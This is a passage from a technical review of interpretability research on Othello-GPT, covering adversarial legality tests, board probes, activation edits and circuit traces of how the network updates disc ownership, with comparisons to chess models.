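Surviving the lowest-rated moves may also be less impressive than it seems. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran a similar attack on chess models and found it about as effective as playing random moves. Their own attack looks one step ahead and plays the legal move after which the model would give the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

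One of their chess models, trained on 10 million random games, chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary testing. It made an error in 67% of games when the opponent played random moves, 52% when the opponent played the lowest-rated moves, and 97% under the look-ahead attack. In about half of the look-ahead attack's successes, the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. Chess games can run longer than any in the training data, which Othello games cannot. Even so, the gap between 52% and 97% shows that a model can withstand the lowest-rated-move attack and still have many faults. No published work seems to have tried the look-ahead attack on Othello-GPT.

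### What passing leaves undecided

If Othello-GPT passed all these tests perfectly, its moves would depend only on the board that the history produced, which would be good evidence that it tracks the board accurately. A network that estimated who owns each disc from rough cues in the move list would probably compute different boards for different histories that lead to the same position, and so fail the compression test.

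But the tests depend only on which moves the model accepts, so a shared routine and a complete, exact list would get the same scores. The compression test can't even detect a faulty legality check, because a model that wrongly accepts B7 on some board will give the same wrong answer for both histories that lead to it.

Simplicity is not conclusive evidence for a shared routine either. A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questions whether applying a few general rules in many places would be any simpler for the network than storing the full conditions for each square. Some of the researchers behind the compression test later retrained models on new tasks, where two mechanisms that produce identical moves in Othello can behave differently.

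### What the errors could reveal

Othello-GPT's mistakes could help show whether it uses the capture rule or heuristics, which a perfect model's moves alone could not. Its held-out games contain some 220 million positions, so an error rate of 0.01% means around 22,000 illegal top choices. Researchers would first need to exclude the positions where the model has the board itself wrong.

They would also need to count legal moves that the model misses. If an exact list lacks one check, the model will give some legal move too little probability, but it will normally have another legal move to put first. The top-choice error rate would therefore almost never register the gap. Chawla and colleagues use a score that does:

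$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel U)}$$

Here $P$ is the ideal prediction, $Q$ the model's prediction, $U$ a uniform guess over all moves, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Their own model of ordinary Othello scored 0.995. In a position with eight legal moves, giving one of them a probability typical of illegal moves lowers $\alpha$ by about 0.5. A model could therefore make this error in about one position in a hundred and still average 0.995, so it could achieve this score while missing quite a few checks for rare rays.

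Sorting the misses by ray pattern would be most informative, using boards on which a single ray makes the move legal. If the model misses a few patterns nearly every time, that would suggest an exact list with gaps. Missing many patterns some of the time would suggest fallible cues, and having the same fault all over the board would suggest a shared routine.

Sorting by length alone is less helpful, because long rays are also rare in training. The symmetry of the starting position makes it possible to hold both length and frequency constant. Reflecting the board across either long diagonal, or rotating it by half a turn, leaves the starting position unchanged. Most ray patterns therefore have three counterparts elsewhere on the board that are the same length and equally common in random play, though their directions may differ. If the model reliably misses one of these patterns but recognises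 the others, it probably learned them separately, which would be evidence against a shared routine.

Comparing a model's errors by square or direction requires balanced data. Cao and colleagues found that in a widely used file of about 990,000 random games, one of the four openings accounts for 10.8% of games instead of the expected 25%, because the file was cut off at a fixed size. Differences in errors could reflect that imbalance rather than the model.

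An incomplete list of exact checks should miss a legal move less often when the move captures along several rays. If a random fraction $p$ of the checks is missing, the chance of missing a move with $r$ capture rays is roughly $p^r$. With 5% of checks missing, that is 5% for one ray and 0.25% for two. Fallible cues would probably also miss fewer moves with several rays, so this pattern alone would not separate the two. Illegal moves distinguish them better. An incomplete list of correct checks never promotes an illegal square, whereas fallible cues should do so most often where several lines nearly qualify, such as a row of opposing discs that ends in an empty square.

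Comparing error rates by how many times the discs on a ray have been flipped helps test whether the model tracks the board correctly. If it does, none of the three hypotheses about legality gives a reason for errors to increase with the number of flips. An increase among moves at the same stage of the game would suggest that the model is wrong about who owns some of the discs.

No published study seems to have sorted Othello-GPT's errors in any of these ways. Cao and colleagues come closest. They had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. They then broke down the probability of an illegal move by move number and by the rule it breaks (occupied square, no capture, or wrong player's turn). The cumulative chance of an illegal move reached about 7% late in the game. Some of this may come from tiny probabilities the model gives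 to every illegal square. If about 50 illegal squares each got a probability of one in 60,000 at every move, nearly 5% of games would contain an illegal move even if the model never misjudged a particular board.

Chess researchers have done more to sort models' illegal moves by type. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) broke down a chess model's illegal moves by piece. Pawns had the lowest error rate, and bishops had a considerably higher one. Pawns make about 30% of human moves and can reach few squares, while bishops move less often and more freely, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of mobility. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) sorted errors by whether the king was in check and whether it was the piece to move. Many errors occurred when the king was in check and the model had to move another piece.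 Such a move can follow that piece's movement rule and still be illegal because it leaves the king under attack.

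## Evidence from reading and editing the board inside the model

A model can predict an illegal move because it tests legality incorrectly or because it represents the board incorrectly. To tell which, researchers have to find the board representation in the network's activations. They have read it with probes and edited it to see whether the predicted moves change to match.

### How researchers found the board

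Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. The researchers then added a hidden layer to the probe so that it could combine the numbers in the residual stream in non-linear ways, and its error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the random network it stayed above 25%, which suggests that the probe was not working out the board from the list of moves by itself.

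This left open whether the network stores the board in a non-linear form or stores something simpler from which the probe calculates the colours. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was doing the calculation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a non-linear representation.

Olah was right. Nanda noticed neurons that fired on every other move, as if they responded to one pattern of colours on Black's turns and the reverse pattern on White's. He trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, and it was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked reasonably well on the other positions once he swapped its answers for black and white. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and the disc's colour follows from that and whose turn it is.

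A short calculation shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let $r$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is theirs, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black when $rt=+1$. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form $ar+bt+c$, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

$$\text{black: } (a+b+c)+(-a-b+c)=2c>0$$

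$$\text{white: } (a-b+c)+(-a+b+c)=2c<0$$

No value of $c$ satisfies both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product $rt$, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probes did so.

Nanda and colleagues then compared the three kinds of probe on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the percentage of squares that each classified correctly.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
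|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

They also trained a linear probe to find the discs that the last move had flipped. Most discs do not flip on any given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of flips the probe finds with the share of its reported flips that are real. The probe's F1 score reached 97 out of 100 at layer 5.

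Cao and colleagues tested the flips more directly, using 1,000 positions in which the move played flips exactly one disc. They paired each of these moves with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc, so the two histories differ only in their last move. The probe's odds that the disc belongs to one player rather than the other differed between the two histories by a factor of more than a million on average (14 in log-odds).

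### What a probe score proves

Much of the board is easy to predict, so an accuracy of 99% is not conclusive. A square outside the centre is empty until someone plays there, and a disc belongs to whoever placed it until someone captures it. A probe could therefore score well by detecting only who placed each disc, even if the network had computed no captures.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how far this would get. The method compares a probe with a floor, which is the accuracy that simple features of the input already give, and a ceiling, which is the best accuracy that the full input allows. For Othello, the floor uses the move number and, for each square, whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago. In effect this is the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board completely. The normalised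 score is the share of the gap between the two that the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For the mine/theirs/empty labels, a linear model gets 80.3% of squares right from the placement features, and a linear probe on Othello-GPT gets 98.6%:

$$U=\frac{0.986-0.803}{1-0.803}=\frac{0.183}{0.197}\approx 0.93$$

For black/white/empty, the floor is 76.2% and the linear probe reaches only 74.5%:

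$$U=\frac{0.745-0.762}{1-0.762}=\frac{-0.017}{0.238}\approx -0.07$$

The linear colour probe is less accurate than a record of which player placed each disc. Garg also gave one probe both the network's activations and these placement features. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for the labels "black" and "white", but raised it from 80.8% to 98.9% for "mine" and "theirs".

When Garg used more flexible models to compute the floor, the mine/theirs figure barely changed (92%). A non-linear colour probe recovered 45% of its gap, but this probably understates what such probes can do. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used, and it reached 89% accuracy. Li and colleagues reported 98.3%, which would recover about nine tenths of the gap above the same floor.

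The comparison rules out that the mine/theirs probe reads only disc placements, but the network could still be estimating flips from rough cues, such as "the opponent has since played on both sides of this disc". Garg notes that a floor which approximated flips heuristically would be higher, which would lower the normalised score. Nobody seems to have computed such a floor, though it would be more useful for testing whether the network uses the rule or heuristics. If rough cues got 98% of squares right, the probe's 99% would be weak evidence that the network computes captures exactly.

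The remaining errors don't settle this either. An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square for every four boards, on average. The probe would get 77% of whole boards right if errors on different squares were independent, and the real share may be higher because errors probably cluster. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game, and that in some late positions the probes give a wrong board at every layer. But some of the errors come from the probe. Garg's linear probe misread 1.4% of squares on the same network where Nanda and colleagues' misread 0.4%, and we can't tell how much of that 0.4% comes from the network.

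### Does the network use one code for all squares?

The linear probes for the board consist of 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. They do not relate the direction for "C5 is mine" to the direction for "F2 is mine". A shared routine would be easier to build if the network stored ownership in the same format for every square, because the same neurons could then process different squares.

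*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, from May 2026, looks for such a format. Its probe learns one vector $\mathbf{r}_s$ for each square and one vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ for each of the three contents. A linear map turns the residual stream into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which records what is on each square, and the score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

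$$\ell_{s,c}=\mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\,\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{f}_c.$$

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each possible content, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 adjustable values, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When the linear probes were compressed to the same size by a standard method, they reached only 85%, so keeping high accuracy at this size depends on separating squares from contents.

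The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the network is never given that layout. About 60% of the squares whose vectors are closest to a given square's vector are also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. In a control where random vectors encoded the same boards, distance explained 24%. So part of the pattern comes from the way discs cluster in real games, and part comes from the network.

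This makes a shared format more plausible, but it describes how a probe can summarise the activations. The researchers explicitly don't claim that Othello-GPT itself separates squares from their contents, and they did not study the mechanism that reads the board. A network could store every square in the same format and have a separate legality check for each ray pattern.

### Probes for illegal moves

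Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations also show that a move was illegal. At each position, they replaced the move played with one that broke a rule because the square was occupied, the move captured nothing or it was the other player's turn. They then read the residual stream after layer 5, once the network had processed the illegal move.

A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A second probe, which identified the type of violation, if any, was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is odd because occupancy is the easiest part of the board to read. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention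 heads.

The second detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the residual stream $z_t$ travels from one move to the next:

$$d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert_2$$

Cao and colleagues compared this step length with its usual value at the same point in legal games, and then the four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four before it. Steps tend to be shorter after an illegal move. The AUROC was 0.68 for illegal moves overall, about 0.76 for moves that capture nothing and about 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. The best overall figure, about 0.75, came from measuring the steps in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of relatively few features from a large dictionary. At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector wrongly flagged 37% of the legal moves they used for comparison.

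The steps are probably shorter because the network has less to update. A legal move always flips at least one disc, while a move that captures nothing should leave the rest of the board unchanged. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, the detector picks up a by-product of updating the board, which would appear whether the network computed flips exactly or roughly. Neither detector shows how the network decides which moves are legal before it makes a prediction. Training never included an illegal move, so the network was never trained to flag one.

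Cao and colleagues' figure of about 7% for illegal moves late in the game is cumulative, although their main text reads as though it were the chance of an illegal move on a single turn. Spread evenly over the game, it is about 0.13% per move. A cumulative figure would rise even if the model were equally reliable throughout, so the rise doesn't show that Othello-GPT follows the rules less well on crowded boards.

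### Comparing models instead of probing squares

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided board probes because a probe can pick up accidental correlations and shows little about how the information fits together. They trained seven language models on Othello games, from GPT-2 to versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model's top-rated move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer features to another's. They argued that if very different models arrive at matching features, those features probably reflect the game.

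The match was often close. On random games, the similarity between mapped features ranged from 73% to 97% when the method had no matched positions to learn from. Squares with similar vectors were also usually adjacent on the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger support for a learned board than the earlier probes gave.

The comparison is weaker evidence for an accurate board than the square-by-square probes, because it used models trained on only 20,000 games. Between 24% and 38% of these models' top-rated moves on random games were illegal, so whatever features they shared were not enough to play by the rules. Two models could also match because both record the move number and the most recent moves. The study does show that the original result was not specific to one small architecture.

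### Changing a disc inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board that the probes find, researchers edit that board in the residual stream and check whether the predicted moves change as the rules require.

After the moves C5, C6, Black may play C7, D6, E3 or F4. Suppose a researcher changes D5 from "theirs" to "mine" inside the network, without changing the list of moves. D6 should become illegal, because it has nothing left to capture. B7 should become legal because it would now capture C6, and F3 because it would capture E4. The original predictions would contain three errors on the edited board, wrongly including D6 and omitting B7 and F3. No game can reach this board in two moves, so the network can't have memorised the answer.

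Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent. They adjusted the residual stream at the latest move in small steps until their non-linear probe reported the desired board, and repeated this after each layer from the fourth onwards. They used 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. Nanda distrusted the method at first, since so powerful a procedure could push the activations far from anything the network normally produces. With linear probes the edit becomes a single addition,

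$$x' = x+\alpha\,p,$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for the new content of the square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues applied it at every layer. If directions found only by reading also work for writing, they are probably the ones the network uses.

In both studies, the researchers took the model's N top-rated moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board. They then counted the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it.

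| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change owner, reachable board (gradient descent) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change owner, unreachable board (gradient descent) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change owner (addition) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (addition) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit after move 30 (addition) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction from a disc just captured | 1.69 | 0.49 |

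Fixing the number of predicted moves this way means that each wrong move displaces a right one, so every mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per position therefore means that at most 6% of the edited positions contained any mistake.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin replaced the whole board at once, in a model with the same architecture trained on 5 million games. Baldwin ran the linear probe in reverse to calculate a residual stream for the board of a different game, then replaced the entire stream at that position with the result. In about 28,000 tests, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5. When the edit was made earlier, the remaining layers mostly restored the board that the moves implied. Later edits left out the work the network would already have done towards finding the legal moves.

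The output wasn't perfect, but in Baldwin's example it clearly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones. This is good evidence that the model splits the task into two parts. The overwritten stream contained almost nothing except a board, so the later layers must be able to largely work out the legal moves from the board alone, though attention heads could still bring in information from earlier positions in the game.

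### Where edits fail

Editing one layer is often not enough. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the state of square C4 and the next layer changed it back. The new state persisted only after repeated edits. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may repair the damage. Nanda's own first edits needed some tuning.

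An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Baldwin turned A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have affected any legal move, but the model wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The board probe showed that B2 had changed owner too, because the directions for A1 and B2 overlap. The predicted moves were correct for the board now represented in the network. Without the probe, the model's legality test would have seemed to depend on an irrelevant disc, as the fallible-cues hypothesis predicts.

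Baldwin found something similar when editing the model's representation of whose turn it was. A linear probe could read whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy, and adding the "black to play" direction after the first layer changed most of the predicted moves correctly. In the example Baldwin examined closely, the model also predicted two illegal moves, because its later layers had rebuilt the board from the new player's point of view and got some discs wrong.

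The clearest failure of editing involved an artificial feature, and it shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that an edit will work. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player had a favourite corner and chose the move nearest to it 80% of the time. A probe identified the favourite corner with up to 99% accuracy, but a probe on the model trained on unbiased games reached 93% on the same task, because discs pile up near the favoured corner. Edits could make the model rank a move towards a new corner first, but they never fully removed the old preference, and stronger edits gave all moves similar probabilities, legal or not.

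Researchers have measured failed edits more systematically in chess models. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) judged edits by the probability the model then gave to legal moves. Edits along linear-probe directions succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits through the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) found that the strength of an edit should fall exponentially as the list of moves gets longer, or the chess model's output stops making sense.

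Because of this sensitivity, a failed edit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a board. The edit may have used a slightly wrong direction or an unsuitable strength, or a later layer may have undone it. Successful edits also need careful interpretation. Edits with the tensor product probes produced almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several discs at once, but the researchers tried every strength from 0.25 to 2.5, in steps of 0.25, separately for each test position. If they kept the best result for each position, the near-zero error count is a best case.

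### What a working board leaves undecided

Edits can also show which discs affect a particular prediction. Li and colleagues edited the squares of a board one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's top-rated move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal almost always had larger effects than the others. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

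This counts against a legality test that relies heavily on irrelevant discs. It doesn't rule out small influences, because the published maps cover a handful of positions and show each square's effect relative to the board's average. The maps also use probabilities, and a legal move's probability can change just because the number of legal moves changes. In the example above, changing D5 raises that number from four to five, so the ideal probability of F4 falls from 1/4 to 1/5, although D5 is not on the ray that makes F4 legal. A sharper test would use the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and would include illegal squares that are nearly legal.

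The low error count on unreachable boards is also mild evidence against fallible cues, because cues that work only because certain discs usually appear together should fail when an edit breaks that pattern. But each board came from changing a single disc in an ordinary game, which left most of the usual patterns intact.

All three hypotheses about legality predict the result of the D5 edit, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. A shared routine would find the new rays when it reads the edited board. In an exact list, the check for D6-D5-D4 would switch off and the checks for B7-C6-D5 and F3-E4-D5 would switch on. With fallible cues, the edit would alter every cue that involves D5, and the totals for D6, B7 and F3 could move far enough to give the same answer. The edit also doesn't show whether the network worked out who owned D5 by exact steps or by rough estimates, because it overwrites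 the result of that computation.

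## Evidence from tracing how the model updates who owns a disc

Researchers have studied how the network computes who owns a disc by tracing individual updates backwards through its layers. They take a linear probe's direction for a statement such as "C4 is mine", measure how much each attention head and neuron contributes along that direction, and then look for what activated the largest contributors.

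The difficult part is captures, because a record of who placed each disc already gets most squares right, as Garg found.

### Which squares are occupied

The network works out which squares are occupied by a separate and much simpler route. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note, traces it to layer 0, the first layer. (The labels in this literature count from zero, so L0N1442 is neuron 1442 in the first layer and head 0.2 is an attention head in the same layer.)

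Layer 0 appears to have one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares that fires only on the move that fills that square. For example, L0N1442 does this for B3 and L0N1198 for B5. The researcher identified these neurons in one game by selecting those that pushed towards "this square is not empty" over 100 times as hard as the layer's average neuron, then checked them by hand in other games.

Attention heads carry the same information forward to later moves. Head 0.2 carries the square filled one move ago, and head 0.3 carries the square filled two moves ago. Other heads in layer 0 attend to all of one player's earlier moves and probably carry the squares filled in the rest of the game, but the note does not verify this.

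Nanda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the weights alone. They calculated what the layer 0 heads write when they read a given move, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. So "empty" inside the network roughly means "nobody has played here", which is equivalent to being empty for every square outside the centre.

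### A neuron that reacts to A4

The best-documented ownership update comes from *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a companion note that follows square C4 through one game. A player had just taken A4, at the top of the same column. After layer 0, the probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4, and after layer 1 it correctly classified the square as "theirs".

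Nearly all of that change came from the MLP in layer 1, which pushed C4 away from "mine" by 0.77 on the probe's scale. Everything before layer 1 pushed it 0.07 in the same direction, while the layer's attention heads pushed it 0.19 towards "mine". A single neuron, L1N421, supplied about 37% of the change. Whenever it fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

L1N421's input came from the starting vector for the move A4 (1.00), the attention heads in layer 0 (1.50) and the MLP in layer 0 (1.12). The MLP's share came almost entirely from L0N260, the neuron that detects a move to A4. The starting vector and L0N260 together made up about 60% of the input, and 60% of 37% is about 22%. The note therefore estimates that the circuit explains 20–25% of the model's update of who owns C4.

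Much of the rest is unexplained. The eight attention heads contributed about equally to the input, and the researcher did not try to interpret their contributions. Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, accounted for another 30% of the MLP's contribution. They also fire rarely, and they shift the model's representation of several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

In 44 of 50 test games, L1N421 fired when a player took A4. In the other six, B4 or C4 was still empty. The researcher concluded that the neuron follows a rule: if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

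The check on B4 involves two steps of suppression. Another neuron, L0N377 in layer 0, fires when a player takes A4 while B4 is empty, and it suppresses L1N421. If B4 has already been played, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry a strong negative signal from that move that switches L0N377 off, so L1N421 can fire. The researcher did not trace the matching check on C4.

L0N377 is probably only part of the explanation, even for B4. The input to L1N421 from layer 0 and the starting vector was 3.62 in one game and 0.78 in another where B4 was empty. The MLP accounts for 1.70 of that drop, but the direct contribution from the attention heads was also 1.30 lower. This compares only two games, so other differences between them may have contributed.

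### The condition the cue leaves out

The rule that L1N421 follows is close to the condition for a capture down column 4, but it lacks the most important part. Using the notation for capture rays, and judging the board just before the move from the point of view of the player taking A4, the two conditions are:

$$\text{Cue}=[\text{A4 played}]\wedge[B(\text{B4})\neq\text{empty}]\wedge[B(\text{C4})\neq\text{empty}]$$

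$$\text{Capture}=[\text{A4 played}]\wedge\bigvee_{n=1}^{6}\text{Ray}(\text{A4},\text{down},n)$$

The cue depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on who owns the discs there. D4 doesn't need to be checked because it is a centre square and is never empty. A capture, however, requires an unbroken run of the other player's discs starting at B4, followed by a disc belonging to the player who took A4.

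Cao and colleagues describe this finding as a circuit for the flanking rule, with a neuron that fires after a flanking move. That is too generous, because flanking is precisely what L1N421 doesn't check. The results from the 50 games show the difference:

| Owners after A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both theirs | 37 | Fires, correct about both |
| B4 or C4 empty | 6 | Silent |
| B4 theirs, C4 mine | 5 | Fires, wrong about C4 |
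| B4 and C4 both mine | 2 | Fires, wrong about both |

So the neuron was correct for B4 and C4 in 37 (84%) of the 44 games in which it fired. The note's count leaves out D4, so the figure for all three squares could be lower.

The missing condition accounts for all seven errors. A disc on A4 can capture B4 or C4 only along the column. If B4 ends up "theirs" and C4 "mine", B4 must already have belonged to the player who took A4, so no run of opposing discs began there and C4 kept its owner. The other two games had a run of opposing discs, but it did not end at one of that player's discs. The move to A4 must have been legal because of a capture in another direction.

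Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who proposed the "bag of heuristics" account in 2024, add that this rule does not carry over to shifted positions on the board. This is evidence against a shared routine, but not against an exact list. The game itself also provides a reason why the cue would not work elsewhere. Moved one column to the left, it would check B3 and C3 and push D3 as well. D3 is outside the centre and may be empty, so the two checks would no longer establish that there are three discs to push.

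### Corrections in later layers

In all seven games where L1N421 misfired, the network eventually got the owners of B4 and C4 right. If a label counts as settled once the probe gives it a probability above 0.8, the correct owners were settled after layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four games and layer 4 in two. The neuron may not be responsible for the whole delay, because in two of the games the probe already labelled one of the squares "theirs" after layer 0, before L1N421 could act.

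The note measures contributions but does not include an ablation. Removing L1N421 would be a useful next step. If the neuron works as described, removing it should make the network settle later in the 37 games where the neuron was right and sooner in the seven where it was wrong.

Lin and colleagues saw similar reversals across many games. The probability that a square was "theirs" rose and fell repeatedly between layers 0 and 4. They took this as a sign that the network adds up many rules that are usually right but sometimes wrong.

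That evidence is suggestive but weaker than the evidence from the misfires. The researchers read every layer with a probe trained on layer 6, and they acknowledge that a separate probe for each layer might give somewhat different results. An exact method could also produce unstable readings. If a network combined the effects of several moves before working out the board, as in the light-switch example, an ownership probe might be inaccurate until the last step. With L1N421, by contrast, researchers can identify the component that pushes the model toward the wrong owner and the condition it fails to check.

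The corrections seem to act on one shared record of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the researchers trained a probe after layer 5, removed the directions it used from the residual stream, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than random guessing. Apparently, the residual stream held no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read at that point, so components with conflicting outputs for a square must push the same values in opposite directions.

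### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs keep their owner on any given move, so a network could get most of the current board by copying an earlier one. In a 2025 bachelor's thesis project, Jim Maar found that most of Othello-GPT's attention heads are suited to this copying. Some attend mainly to moves by one player and some to moves by the other. A head's attention to each earlier position in the move sequence hardly depends on the game and usually declines with distance.

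The split between players matters because the relative label of an uncaptured disc switches every turn. Heads that look back an even number of moves can therefore copy the label unchanged, while heads that look back an odd number have to reverse it. Let $r_t(s)$ be $+1$ if the disc on square $s$ is mine after move $t$, and $-1$ if it is theirs. A simplified version of Maar's hypothesis is then

$$\hat r_t(s)=\sum_{k\ge 1} w_k(s)\,(-1)^k\,r_{t-k}(s),$$

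where the weight $w_k(s)$ is smaller for more distant moves and larger for a move that flipped the disc on $s$. The sum is a weighted vote among earlier boards, in which the most recent flip usually counts for most.

In one of Maar's examples, the residual stream represented the disc on D4 as "theirs" at the start of layer 1. (Maar numbers columns from zero and calls this square D3.) The attention heads changed the label to "mine", drawing mainly on a position three moves earlier, where the disc had last flipped. "Mine" was correct before the latest move. The MLP in the same layer then detected that the latest move had captured the disc and changed the label back to "theirs".

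To measure how much of the heads' behaviour this explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to its average value plus the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped". Maar then ran the heads on this reduced input and used a probe to read the owners of the occupied squares from their output. Over 64,000 games, the result agreed with the output of the unmodified attention layer 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. With the "flipped" direction alone, overall agreement was 76.8%.

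These figures measure how well the simplified account matches the attention layer, not how often the layer is right about the board. Random guessing would agree about half the time if the two labels were equally common. Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation and thinks the heads do something more complicated.

Singh and colleagues, who developed the method for finding rule-based neurons, describe Maar's mechanism as explicitly not rule-based. This description is only partly fair, because "a disc keeps its owner unless someone captures it" is one of the rules of Othello, and copying is a sensible way to apply it. But the heads copy inexact information, because they can read earlier boards only in the unfinished state the previous layer left them in. Maar found that in each layer the board is very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after it. A vote among several such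 boards can correct an error in one of them, but it can also go wrong when old information outweighs new.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same kind of copying in a smaller model with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. They broke each component's output into features from a learned dictionary and traced one feature that represents six squares. One attention head copied information from the current player's earlier move, and another from the opponent's. They suggest that the model may make some illegal predictions when outdated information about the board outweighs newer information, but they did not test this.

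They also traced a capture, and this time the network took colour into account. In three consecutive moves, White, Black and White had placed adjacent discs in a line, so the last move captured the middle disc. Attention heads in layer 0 retrieved all three moves and who made each one. The MLP in layer 1 then acted as an AND gate, marking the middle disc as flipped when it received the white-black-white pattern.

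This is much closer to Othello's capture rule than L1N421 is, because it includes the disc at the far end. It could still fail, since the player who placed a disc may no longer own it. The trace covers a single game, and He and colleagues explicitly decline to generalize from it.

### A failed test of neurons for individual flips

Maar also looked for neurons that carry out particular flips. In the D4 example, the neuron responsible was L1N1411. Judging by its weights, it fires when a player plays F6, G7 or H8 and captures every disc on the diagonal between that square and a disc on C3.

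This suggested the general hypothesis that each flip rule has its own neurons. Maar defined a rule by the square of the disc at the far end, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. These rules are the same 1,036 patterns that determine legal moves, read from the far end of the line instead of from the empty square. Neuron L1N1411 would cover three of them.

Across 10,000 games, Maar compared each neuron's average activation when a rule applied with its average when the rule didn't. If the difference exceeded 0.17, Maar counted the neuron as following the rule. Most rules were followed by no neurons or a handful, but some were followed by a great many, especially in later layers.

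In the main test, Maar's program worked out which flip rules applied to each move, kept the neurons assigned to those rules and replaced all the others with their average activations. It then looked at squares where the original network's answer about whether a disc was flipped had changed from one layer to the next, and checked whether the reduced network gave the same answer. As a baseline, Maar replaced every neuron with its average. The selected neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following a rule that the test replaced relatively few.

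Maar had expected the test to succeed and considers the result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Maar also cautions that the test covered one specific set of rules, that the threshold for assigning neurons could have been stricter, and that the code may have a bug, since Maar thoroughly checked the setup on only one example.

The test could fail for at least two further reasons, even if the network has neurons for flips. First, neurons that fire during a flip may do something else. When Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that fire only when a particular square flips, just two of the top four pushed that square towards "theirs". The other two had different functions related to the square.

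The second is that the test also counts cases where a later layer undoes a flip that an earlier layer marked by mistake. No flip rule applies to such a square, so the program may have removed the neurons that make the correction. A network with many cues like L1N421, and other neurons to correct them, would do badly on this test. A network that computes flips exactly but spreads each check over several neurons might also do badly.

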